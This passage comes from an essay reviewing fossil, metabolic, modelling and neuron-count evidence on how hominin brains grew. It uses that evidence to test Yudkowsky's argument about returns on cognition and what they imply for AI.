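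- 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago: little or no change;
- 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago: growth;
- 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago: little or no change;
- 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago: growth.

The boundaries between phases are blurred, and the result depends on the interval length. With 50,000-year intervals, the growth phases look like random wandering, while with 200,000-year intervals, it is the flat phases that look this way. Gingerich found no simple explanation for the turning points, whether in the climate, other animals or hominin behaviour.

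*Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (Du, Zipkin and colleagues, 2018) describes a smoother rise. The researchers studied skulls between 3.2 and 0.5 million years old, 94 of them according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *the progressive evolution of human brain size* (2018). They grouped the skulls into 200,000-year intervals and compared six models, including random wandering, no change, a jump between two levels and a steady trend. The steady trend fitted by far the best and explained about 68 per cent of the variation. Because they used logarithms, a steady trend means constant percentage growth, so brains added more cubic centimetres in each successive million years. This fits Yudkowsky's description well, since the growth is linear on a logarithmic scale and superlinear in volume.

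The two results conflict less than they seem to, because none of the six models had two flat stretches and two rises, and longer intervals tend to smooth out bursts.

Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, fitted connected straight lines to brain sizes from 987 ape and hominin skulls. Brain size changed little until 2.1 million years ago, rose steeply until 1.3 million years ago, and then rose less than half as steeply. The last slope is very uncertain (0.14 ± 0.13, compared with 0.35 ± 0.04 before it), and more than half of the skulls are from the last hundred years and have an unusually low average brain size. Still, like Gingerich's, the fit shows a burst of growth starting about 2 million years ago, followed by slower growth. Diniz Filho (2019) mentions earlier research that found some stasis in relative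 brain size between 1.5 and 0.5 million years ago.

Brain size seems more likely to have grown in bursts than along a smooth curve. Yudkowsky's description fits the three million years as a whole but not every period within them. If we had fossils only from 2 million to 700,000 years ago, we would probably conclude that growth had almost stopped. What the later recovery implies about returns depends on why growth had paused.

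Brains grew far more slowly than selection could have made them grow, as the guppy experiment had suggested. They grew by about 13 standard deviations in 127,600 generations, which is about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. Gingerich estimates that the typical change from one generation to the next, up or down, was between 0.003 and 0.15 standard deviations, depending on how much he smoothed the data. Even at the lowest of these rates, steady growth would have produced the whole increase in a little over 4,000 generations.

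### Allowing for body size

Larger animals usually have larger brains, so some of the growth may reflect larger bodies. Miller and colleagues used data on other primates, and the family relationships among them, to predict each hominin's brain size from its body mass. For *Homo sapiens*, the prediction is 438 cm³, less than a third of the actual figure. A previous analysis had found the human brain to be only 10 per cent larger than expected. Miller and colleagues object that it did not account for the relationships among species and included humans in the data used to make the prediction, which pulls the prediction towards the human value.

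Larger bodies account for about 56 per cent of the growth in brain size between *Australopithecus afarensis* and *Homo erectus*, measured in logarithms. Female *Homo erectus* weighed nearly twice as much as female *Australopithecus afarensis*, which raises the brain size predicted from body mass from 289 to 438 cm³. Average body mass didn't change between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, so all of the later growth was in relative brain size. If we put the average *Homo erectus* at 1 million years ago, as in the first row of the growth table, relative brain size grew by 16 per cent per million years before that date and by 60 per cent per million years after it. Correcting for body size therefore strengthens the case that growth accelerated, but the body masses for *Australopithecus afarensis* and *Homo erectus* each come from only four individuals.

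Miller and colleagues also tested directly for acceleration. They compared four models of how relative brain size changed after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. They scored each model by how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for complexity, so lower scores are better. A model with both acceleration and a trend towards larger brains scored −23.4, one with acceleration but no trend scored −21.9, and one with a steady trend scored −17.6. These results favour acceleration, but the test used only nine species averages.

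Hominins look even more unusual when compared with mammals in general. In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) studied 1,504 species and found that brain mass plotted against body mass on logarithmic scales follows a curve. Brain size changes about 44 per cent less with body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest. Biologists had long assumed a straight line, which would mean that brain mass rises as a fixed power of body mass. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found similar curves almost everywhere among 4,679 species from seven classes of animals. Miller and colleagues had assumed a straight line, so their percentages might change somewhat, but the human brain would still be far larger than expected.

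After allowing for the curve, Venditti and colleagues estimate that relative brain size evolved 23 times faster on the branch leading to humans than the background rate for mammals. They found a long-term trend towards relatively larger brains in only three orders: primates, carnivores and rodents. The trend was strongest in primates, where it has lasted for more than 55 million years. Hominins therefore continued an old primate trend, but much faster.

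### Growth within species and replacement of species

The average brain size of hominins can rise even if no species changes, because the average goes up when a small-brained species dies out. To separate this effect from growth within species, Du and colleagues followed each lineage through intervals of 300,000 years. Growth within lineages accounted for 88 per cent of the total increase when they divided the fossils into a few species, and for 64 per cent when they divided them into more. The rest came from new species with larger brains and from extinctions, such as the disappearance of *Paranthropus* from eastern Africa about 1.4 million years ago.

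Du and colleagues also calculated how much brains would grow under constant selection of typical strength. Studies of many traits in living species give a typical selection strength of 0.28, and data on modern people suggest an evolvability of 0.006 per cent for brain size. Over 300,000 years, or 11,110 generations, the expected growth is (1 + 0.00006 × 0.28)^11,110, a factor of about 1.2. Growth within lineages exceeded this only between 1.7 and 1.4 million years ago. They infer that selection for larger brains came in episodes, separated by periods of stability or random drift too short to show up in the fossils.

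Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, also found that later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier ones. This increase was faster in more recent species. They studied 285 skulls and repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different family trees, dates and classifications of disputed fossils. After accounting for the increase within species and for body size, they found no additional trend over time from one species to the next.

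The researchers found no link between brain and body size within a species, but their method would tend to hide one. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no body mass estimate, so the researchers gave each of these a random value from a plausible range. However, a different way of filling the gaps gave the same results, and the link is weak in living primates too.

Püschel and colleagues reject long standstills interrupted by sudden growth. This is hard to reconcile with Gingerich's flat phases, but a single trend line for each species can hide pauses. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, see the growth as episodic and very irregular, and argue that it occurred independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*. If so, it probably did not depend on a single lucky mutation.

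### Late hominins with small brains

*Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. It was about a metre tall and had a brain no larger than that of *Australopithecus*, yet it had sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Its skull and teeth suggest that it descended from early *Homo erectus* on Java. If so, brain size in its lineage fell by half.

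*Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* examines whether the decrease in brain size in *Homo floresiensis* would be normal for a primate whose body was getting smaller. If the species descended from an average *Homo erectus*, the decrease would be normal only at a body weight of about 16 kg. If it descended from a smaller-brained ancestor such as *Homo habilis*, the decrease would be normal at any weight from 16 to 24 kg. Either way, a lineage that had evolved a large brain could lose it again, at least on an island.

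*Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of only 465 to 610 cm³, yet it lived at the same time as Neanderthals and possibly the first *Homo sapiens*. Gingerich excluded both small-brained species from his analysis because they are clearly distinct from the lineage leading to modern humans. This is reasonable for describing our own ancestry, but the rising curve then describes only one successful branch, so we can't assume from it that selection favoured larger brains in hominins generally.

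Neanderthals also had some of the largest brains, although their lineage died out. Their average brain volume was only about 4 per cent below that of fossil *Homo sapiens*, and Püschel and colleagues found that Neanderthal brain size increased faster over time than that of any other species.

### The dispute over recent shrinkage

Researchers disagree about how brain size changed within our own species. Püschel and colleagues report that brains grew larger over the history of *Homo sapiens*, while Villmoare and Grabowski find no change over the last 300,000 years. Others think that brains have become smaller since the last ice age. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* gives a decrease of about 10 per cent, or 100 to 150 ml, over the last 10,000 years, and *Shrunken Social Brains?* describes the decrease as more than the reduction in body size would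 explain.

In 2021, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued that the shrinkage began much more recently, about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by the group, so individuals no longer needed such large brains, and compared this with the evolution of ants.

Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed the data and disagreed. Of the 987 skulls, 578 were in the final 100-year category, but only 23 came from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, which adopted farming at different times. The most recent group averaged 1,297 cm³, whereas published worldwide averages for living people range from about 1,340 to 1,460 cm³. Unusually small skulls in the most recent group could make it look as if brains had recently shrunk.

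Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the data for each century to give the recent skulls less weight. They found no significant change of direction in either the last 300,000 years (p = 0.739) or the last 30,000 (p = 0.259), and no overall trend. The paper gives almost identical trend slopes and the same trend p-value for both periods, which may be a copying error. DeSilva and colleagues have since defended their original conclusion, pointing out that the reanalysis used only parts of their data.

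Villmoare and Grabowski's objections seriously weaken the case for a sudden drop 3,000 years ago. But they don't show that brain size stayed constant, because a modest decrease could easily go undetected in 23 skulls from different populations. Published averages for living people are 1 to 9 per cent below the fossils' 1,478 cm³, so a small decrease at some point is plausible.

*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) compares a mathematical model of brain growth with the fossils. In the model, brain size peaks about 180,000 years ago and then falls by about 20 g. This decline starts earlier and is smaller than most claims of shrinkage suggest. The model comes from *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), in which hominin brains expand without direct selection for brain size.

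### Volume and ability

Brain volume is a useful guide to ability when the differences are large. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that, among primates, absolute brain volume predicts cognitive ability better than measures that correct for body mass. A threefold increase very probably brought hominins some cognitive benefit.

We can infer much less from smaller differences. A 10 per cent decrease is only about one standard deviation in brain size among people alive today, so even if the average brain did shrink this much, many people now have larger brains than the average person had 10,000 years ago. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation* points out that culture and technology advanced while brains were supposedly shrinking, and argues that brain anatomy is a poor guide to intelligence. The example shows that technology can improve without larger brains, but not whether individuals became more or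 less intelligent, because each generation starts with the tools and knowledge of the previous one.

We also can't tell from a brain's volume how many neurons it has or how they are organised. The tools attributed to *Homo floresiensis* suggest that organisation can matter a great deal, if that species made them. Yudkowsky acknowledges that inferring better algorithms from larger brains takes several steps. Ability need not have risen in proportion to volume. The average *Homo sapiens* brain is 3.2 times as large as that of *Australopithecus afarensis*, but we have no comparable figure for the difference in ability.

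## What a growing brain says about returns

Selection could have enlarged hominin brains far faster than it did, so for most of the time the benefits and drawbacks of a larger brain must have been roughly in balance. Yudkowsky analyzes this balance in economic terms. Because it shifted towards larger brains over time, he thinks returns on thinking can't have fallen steeply. His argument depends on what made larger brains a net advantage, but it doesn't require exact fossil dates.

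### Where the last unit of energy goes

Cells run on ATP, a small molecule that carries chemical energy and that the body can use almost anywhere. Suppose that in some species an extra unit of ATP would lead to more surviving offspring if it went to the immune system than if it went to the brain. Animals with slightly smaller brains and stronger immune systems would then leave more descendants, and selection would move energy out of brains. The immune system would run out of its most valuable uses for extra energy, while the brain would lose its least valuable uses first. The shift would stop once marginal returns were equal, meaning that the last unit of ATP added the same fitness in both places.

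The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets the brain do the same cognitive work on 19 per cent, and asks where the saved energy would go. He describes two situations in which the brain would shrink.

In one case, thinking better no longer helps much. People whose rooms are already as bright as they like will buy efficient light bulbs, keep the same brightness and spend less on lighting. Similarly, a hunter who already outwits the average deer gains little from outwitting it more easily, so the energy saved by a more efficient brain is worth more elsewhere in the body.

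In the other case, better thinking would help, but extra neurons add little to it. Suppose every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of effort, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on. Nine meals then take 45 + 9 = 54 units. A machine that makes buns without effort saves nine units, but the tenth hot dog takes ten, so 54 units still aren't enough for a tenth meal. A brain would be in the same position if one part became more efficient while another part, which it needed just as much, kept getting harder to extend.

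Hominin brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, by Yudkowsky's figure. He infers that better brain designs made additional tissue more valuable, and that neither thinking nor neurons had sharply diminishing returns.

Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became worth using for more jobs. Yudkowsky's example is lighting, where total spending can rise either because lamps need less electricity or because electricity gets cheaper. But for brains he considers only better designs, although animals can also sustain a larger brain when food is easier to get.

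### A model of the best brain size

A small model shows how much this omission matters. Let n be the size of the brain, a the efficiency of its design, and c the fitness cost of each unit of brain. The amount of thinking is then an, and

fitness = (an)^β/β − cn.

The number β sets how quickly the benefits of thinking level off. If β were 1, each unit of thinking would add the same benefit. If β is 0.5, it takes four times as much thinking to double the benefit.

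One more unit of brain adds a benefit of a^β × n^(β−1) and costs c. The best size is where the two are equal, which gives

n = (a^β/c)^(1/(1−β)).

For β = 0.5 this is a/c², so the brain becomes four times as large if the design becomes four times as efficient or if the cost per unit halves.

As β approaches zero, the benefits become logarithmic, so fitness is ln(an) − cn and the best size is 1/c, which doesn't depend on the efficiency a. This is because ln(an) equals ln(a) + ln(n), so a better design adds the same amount to fitness at every brain size. If β is negative, the benefits approach a ceiling, as with the well-lit rooms, and a better design reduces the best size.

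The table shows what a fourfold larger brain would require if only the design or only the cost changed.

| β | Improvement in design | Or fall in cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.4 times as efficient | to 76% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | to 50% |
| 0.2 | 256 times | to 33% |
| 0 (logarithmic) | no improvement is enough | to 25% |
| −1 | improvement shrinks the brain | to 6% |

Brains can therefore grow a lot while returns diminish. With β = 0.5 and a design four times as efficient, a brain four times as large does sixteen times as much thinking for only four times the benefit. Yudkowsky is right that growth driven by better designs rules out steeply diminishing returns, but such growth does not show that returns were constant, let alone accelerating.

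Energy that is easier to obtain can also produce the same skull with no improvement in design. If the burden of supporting each unit of brain halves, the brain again becomes four times as large, but it does only four times as much thinking and the benefit doubles. Even the logarithmic returns of Yudkowsky's "fizzle" are compatible with a fourfold larger brain if that burden fell to a quarter, or with the threefold growth in the fossil record if it fell to a third. A rise in the value of thinking has the same effect on the best size as a fall in the burden, so stronger selection for intelligence could also enlarge the brain without a better design.

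Easier access to energy and better brain designs may also have reinforced each other. Yudkowsky points out that a million-dollar innovation that improves every process by 1 per cent is a terrible investment for a company worth 10 million dollars and a great one for a company worth a billion. In the model with β = 0.5, if each unit of brain tissue reduces fitness by half as much, a 1 per cent better design adds twice as much fitness, because the improvement now applies to a larger brain. Yudkowsky thinks such a feedback loop may have contributed to hominin evolution but sees very little way to estimate its strength.

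He also makes a more modest argument from the size of the increase. Five million years of evolution produced humans without, say, a hundredfold increase in brain size. He offers this against some people's argument that each equal gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, which would block an intelligence explosion. The evidence does refute the claim that human intelligence required enormous extra hardware. But brain size grew fourfold, which is two doublings, and each doubling could still have brought only the same fixed gain. To rule that out, we would need to know how much hominin intelligence increased and how much of the increase came from better designs.

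### Brains, thinking and offspring

The number β combines two returns. A larger brain may think better, which is the cognitive return on brain size, and better thinking may lead to more offspring, which is the fitness return on cognition. If cognition rises as brain size to the power p, and the fitness benefit rises as cognition to the power q, then β is p × q.

If β is 0.5, p could be 1 and q 0.5. Cognition then rises in proportion to brain size, and only its usefulness for having children levels off. But p could also be 0.25 and q 2. Larger brains then bring sharply diminishing cognitive gains, but small differences in cognition have large effects on fitness, perhaps because the cleverest individuals win most of the contests. The best brain size responds exactly the same way in both cases.

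Only p matters for the argument about AI, because AI systems are not built to reproduce. Yudkowsky separates the two returns and notes that John von Neumann, his usual example of extreme intelligence, had only one child. But his inference from growing brains shows only that both returns were positive and that their combination did not fall too steeply, so it can't show that p was high.

There is little direct evidence of how much a larger brain improves cognition. Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ among people, but warns that good nutrition or resistance to parasites in childhood could raise both. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, a study of octopuses, squid and their relatives, cites a comparison of mammals and birds in which species with larger brains showed more self-control in experiments. Larger brains seem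 to help, but neither finding shows whether doubling brain size a second time helps as much as the first.

Cognition can also improve without a larger brain. *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* (Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) compared mice bred for high resting metabolic rates, mice bred for low ones, and unselected mice. The high-rate mice had larger guts but not larger brains, yet they did better on the cognitive tasks. More energy may therefore improve thinking in ways that can't be measured from a skull.

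### How hominins paid for the brain

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight and is three times as large as a chimpanzee's, according to the review *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates*. Yet humans and chimpanzees use very similar amounts of energy at rest per kilogram of body weight. Either the rest of the human body must use less energy, or brain tissue must have come to need unusually little.

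Aiello and Wheeler (1995) proposed in *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis* that the energy for a larger brain came from a smaller gut. The liver, stomach and intestines use as much energy as the brain, and the human digestive tract is smaller than expected for a primate of our size. Meat and other rich foods take less digesting than leaves do. Once hominins ate more of them, the last unit of energy used by the gut added less fitness than before, so selection could move energy to the brain until the marginal returns were equal again. In the model, this is a fall in c.

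In a 1996 lecture, *Brains and guts in human evolution*, Aiello called the change in diet a "prime releaser" of brain growth rather than a "prime mover". Better food made it possible to fuel a larger brain, but natural selection would favour growth only if more thinking still brought some benefit.

The trade-off with the gut has not held up as a general rule. *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) examined brains and other organs in 100 species of mammals, including 23 primates. After correction for fat-free body mass, species with larger brains did not have smaller guts, nor were their other expensive organs smaller. They did tend to have less fat, but fat uses little energy, so this is not a simple exchange of one expensive tissue for another. The anthropologist Jack Baker told LiveScience that even the trade-off with fat does not appear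 among primates (*Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*).

*Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* describes these results as refuting the expensive-tissue hypothesis. They do refute the idea that mammals generally offset the energy used by larger brains with smaller guts, but they are weaker evidence about hominins, whose diet changed in an unusual way and whose guts are small.

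Studies of fish give the hypothesis more support. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, found that cichlid species with larger brains had smaller guts and invested more in their young. The large-brained guppies from the breeding experiment also had smaller guts. Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, looked for ways the guppies might compensate for this, but the large-brained fish were no more eager to feed and digested their food no more efficiently. The guppies are better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison between species, because the researchers selected only on brain size and gut size changed with it, but they can't establish where hominins got the energy for larger brains.

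Navarrete's team suggested several other sources of energy. Early humans needed good food all year round, such as meat or underground tubers, and saved energy by walking upright efficiently. Karin Isler considered shared child care even more important. In innovations-report's *No need to shrink guts to have a larger brain*, she explained that ape mothers get no help and can raise an offspring only every five to eight years, whereas human mothers with help can have both large-brained children and shorter gaps between births. With shared care, a large brain reduces fitness less, even if it uses as much energy as before.

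Cooking may also have made larger brains easier to feed. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* reports that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, which supports the constant cost per unit in the model above. An ape has limited time to feed each day, and raw food yields few calories, so it cannot support both a very large body and a great many neurons. On this account, great apes use the energy for large bodies instead of more neurons. Cooked food provides more energy for less chewing and digestion, so it would relax the limit.

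Brains can also evolve to be smaller when they are hard to sustain. Two groups of rodents living high in the mountains have smaller brains than their relatives lower down, and *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* attributes this to the difficulty of supplying a large brain with oxygen and fuel.

Together, these studies make it likely that more readily available energy contributed to the growth of hominin brains, but none of them estimates how far the fitness penalty of brain tissue fell. Without that estimate, we can't calculate how much of the growth is left for better designs to explain, so we can't use the growth to estimate β.

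### Growing a brain in a simulation

A child needs energy to grow a brain as well as to run it. McElreath (2018) notes in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that the human brain stops growing by the age of ten, long before the body does, which leaves children small and vulnerable for longer. In *A model for brain life history evolution*, González-Forero, Faulwasser and Lehmann (2017) model these demands year by year.

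Each simulated female divides her energy for growth between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. The brain spends some of its energy on learning and remembering skills for getting food. Better skills bring in more energy, which allows more growth, and evolution adjusts how she divides the energy at each age. The model can predict brain size in kilograms because the amounts of energy that tissues need come from measurements of real people.

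González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, added other people to the model. A female now gets energy by foraging alone, by foraging with a partner, by outwitting another individual, or by joining a partner to outwit another pair. They tried different mixtures of these challenges and compared the evolved adults with real hominins. The mixture that best matched *Homo sapiens* was 60 per cent ecological challenges (an individual against nature), 30 per cent cooperation against nature, 10 per cent competition between groups, and no competition between individuals.

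These percentages are each challenge's share of the mixture, not its contribution to brain growth. Cooperation made brains smaller in the model, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills and save the energy needed for their own. Competition sometimes favoured larger brains, but with bodies smaller than those of humans. When competition was frequent, getting food could become so hard that growing a brain was no longer worthwhile, and individuals reproduced early instead. Only ecological challenges produced brains and bodies of human size.

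Comparisons between living species partly agree. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara found in *Why big brains?* (2021) that diet was consistently associated with brain size in primates, with some support for social life as a driver. Such correlations can't easily establish causes, since large groups may favour larger brains or be made possible by them.

The 60–30–10 split is less precise than it looks. The researchers searched for the mixture that best reproduced adult brain and body mass, which meant adjusting three independent shares to match two measurements. The model's match to much of the timing of human childhood and adolescence is more impressive, although they had set several other values by hand to match human growth. McElreath points out that some of the size predictions are sensitive to how skill translates into reproductive success, and that data on how quickly people gain skills with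 age are scarce.

In the model, human-sized brains evolved only when the returns on skill diminished weakly. The best matches for *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* had strongly diminishing returns, while those for Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* had weakly diminishing ones. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have caused the change by giving people more that was worth learning.

But these are returns from skill to food, not from brain size to skill. In the model, an adult's skill is proportional to the mass of her brain:

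skill = brain mass × (share of brain energy used for skills × energy use per kilogram of brain) / energy cost per unit of memory.

With the values in González-Forero's 2024 version, this is 0.5 × 313 / 50, or about 3.1 terabytes of skill per kilogram, so a brain of 1.3 kg holds about 4 terabytes. In the model, a brain twice as large always holds twice as much, so the cognitive return, p, is 1 by assumption. The simulation therefore provides no evidence about p.

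The researchers also used the same metabolic energy requirements for every species. Brains grew from the size of *Homo habilis* to that of *Homo sapiens* without needing less energy to store each skill, so growth did not require a better design, at least in this model. González-Forero lists high energy use by memory among the conditions that favour large brains. Memory that used less energy would presumably make brains smaller, just as efficient bulbs reduce the electricity used in a room that is already bright enough. Yudkowsky's comparison with the Jevons paradox would lead us to expect the opposite.

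The 2024 version follows evolution step by step instead of calculating only where it ends. In one run, adult brain size evolves from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg without direct selection for it. Fertility in the model depends only on the amount of mature ovarian follicles, which contain eggs nearly ready for release, and the chance of survival is constant. A larger brain can therefore affect fitness only indirectly, for example by providing energy that supports more follicles. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* acknowledges that the absence of direct selection follows necessarily from these assumptions. Thinking could still bring a fitness return in the ordinary sense, by helping individuals get more food and therefore have more children.

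The history is also less convincing than its endpoints. In the simulation, Neanderthals reach their full brain size much too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling near the right value.

Still, the step-by-step version raises a difficulty for the idea of equal marginal returns. By the end of the run, slightly smaller brains would have increased fitness, but they did not evolve. Genes in the model control how much effort goes into growing each tissue at each age, and no available change in that effort could shrink the brain without a loss elsewhere. The imbalance is small, so it only slightly weakens Yudkowsky's inference. The influence of ancestry is a bigger problem. Large-bodied ancestors evolved human-sized brains, but a lineage that started with small bodies lost its brain almost entirely under the same conditions, including the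 same returns on skill and the same energy needs of brain tissue.

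## More neurons or a better design

The human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but the difference in what the two species can do looks much more than fourfold. Better organisation might explain the rest, and how much it explains matters for the argument about AI. Hominin evolution is mainly evidence about what more hardware achieves if extra neurons explain most of the difference, but it is evidence about how hard better designs are to find if better organisation does.

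Yudkowsky thinks the differences between humans and chimpanzees are "almost certainly algorithmic". He reasons that if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner, because strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly. The guppy experiment and Gingerich's growth rates support his claim about speed. But richer food or shared child care could also have allowed brains of the same design to grow larger, so better algorithms need not explain the delay.

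The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel makes the best-known case for the other side in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), which concludes that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected in a primate brain of its size. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, makes the same claim against Yudkowsky in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). In his view, humans crossed the threshold to language because their brains did about ten times as much computation while learning. He attributes a factor of three to larger brains, another three to a longer childhood, and the rest to adjustments in design.

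These figures are too round to give a precise factor for design. They imply only 1.1, but if the first two factors were 2.5 each, design would have to account for 1.6. Cannell is also dividing up computation, not ability, and equal amounts of computation need not contribute equally to ability.

### Counting neurons in a soup

For decades, textbooks stated that the human brain had 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support the neurons. In 2007 Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent informally asked senior neuroscientists where the numbers came from. Most thought the count was well established, but none could name an original source. Published estimates for separate parts of the brain added up to anywhere from 85 billion to more than 120 billion neurons.

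Neurons are much denser in some places than in others, so a count from a few thin slices can be badly wrong. Herculano-Houzel and Lent avoided this problem by cutting the brain into its main parts and breaking each part down with detergent until only the cell nuclei remained, floating in liquid. They stirred the liquid, counted the nuclei in a few small samples and multiplied up to the full volume. Each cell has one nucleus, so this gave the number of cells. An antibody that attaches to the nuclei of neurons showed what proportion were neurons.

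With this method, Frederico Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found an average of 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells in men's brains. They studied only four brains, and the mathematician Alain Goriely argued in 2025 that this is too few for such an exact figure. An error of 10 or 20 per cent would hardly matter when comparing species, which differ by far more.

### Two ways to build a larger brain

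Neuron counts from several species show that brain mass rises faster with the number of neurons in rodents than in primates. Mass scales as the number of neurons to the power of 1.55 in rodents and 1.056 in primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 35 times as heavy, while a primate brain is only about 11 times as heavy.

This is because the average rodent neuron, including all its branches, is bigger in brains with more neurons, while the average primate neuron stays about the same size. The difference is large at human scale, as the predictions for a 1.5 kg brain show.

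| | Rodent rule | Primate rule | Actual human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

The cerebral cortex is the brain's folded outer layer, which handles much of perception, planning and language. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps control movement and contributes to some kinds of thinking. The human cortex accounts for 82 per cent of the brain's mass but only 19 per cent of its neurons.

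To have 86 billion neurons, a rodent would need a brain of about 35 kg, several times the mass of the largest whale brain. Among living animals, the capybara, a giant South American rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a 75 g brain, while the capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion in a 52 g brain and behaves much more flexibly.

If hominins followed the primate rule, the 3.2-fold growth in brain size from *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo sapiens* gave them about 3.0 times as many neurons, compared with only 2.1 times as many under the rodent rule. Hominins therefore gained more neurons from the same increase in brain size because of a change in how brains grow, which the magazine Sapiens dates to more than 60 million years ago, soon after primates separated from their rodent-like relatives.

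The extra neurons are therefore hard to treat purely as added resources, since an earlier improvement in design had made them feasible. This also fits the idea that hominin brains improved steadily because evolution had already found a design that was easy to extend. Hominin fossils would not show that earlier search.

### What an ordinary neuron count leaves open

*The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (Herculano-Houzel, 2012) concludes that the human brain follows the primate pattern. The whole brain has 92 per cent of the predicted number of neurons, which is a good match. But the cortex has only 64 per cent, which Herculano-Houzel describes as slightly below expectations, and extra neurons in the cerebellum make up much of the shortfall. The human cortex may have departed from the primate pattern, or the scaling rule may be inaccurate at this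 size. The original sample contained no other primate brain heavier than about 100 g, so the prediction for humans is a long extrapolation.

Dissolving a brain destroys its wiring, which is a more serious limitation for the debate with Yudkowsky. Two brains with the same number of neurons could run very different algorithms, and the method would give the same count for both. Herculano-Houzel herself allows for differences in the relative size of cortical areas and in the fibres that connect them. Her counts refute the claim that humans have an exceptional number of neurons for a primate brain of their size, but they don't refute Yudkowsky's claim about algorithms.

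Having more neurons might in itself produce a large gain in ability. Humans have roughly three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas have roughly three times as many as baboons. Herculano-Houzel thinks a threefold increase may matter much more in an already large brain, because neurons work in combination and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. She also suggests that there may be thresholds. If she is right, adding neurons would bring accelerating returns. But most possible combinations are useless, and she has no measurements of ability that could test the idea.

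### Elephants, whales and crows

Elephants and whales have larger brains than people but do not outthink them, and neuron counts explain part of the reason. The table combines Herculano-Houzel's figures for humans and the two South American mammals with later counts for an elephant, by her group, and for birds, by Seweryn Olkowicz, Pavel Němec and colleagues. For birds, the last column gives neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the cortex.

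| Animal | Brain mass | All neurons | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
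| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but almost 98 per cent of them are in its cerebellum, perhaps because controlling a trunk takes so many. In 2009, before anyone had counted an elephant's neurons, Herculano-Houzel calculated that it would have 23 billion under the rodent rule and 241 billion under the primate rule. The actual total is close to the primate figure only by coincidence, because the cortex has less than a tenth of the 62 billion neurons that the primate rule predicts, while the cerebellum has about twelve times as many as the rodent rule predicts. Neither rule works for elephants, and the total number of neurons is a poor guide to intelligence.

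The number of neurons in the cortex looks like a better guide. In 2005, Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke proposed that intelligence across species depends most on this number and on how fast signals travel between the neurons. Ranking species by cortical neurons puts humans well ahead of elephants, but it may not put them ahead of whales. In 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. They sampled slices of tissue, so their figure is not directly comparable with counts from dissolved brains. If it is roughly right, humans do not have the most cortical neurons, and something else must explain why humans built telescopes and whales did not. The explanation need not be a better brain, since whales have no hands and live in water.

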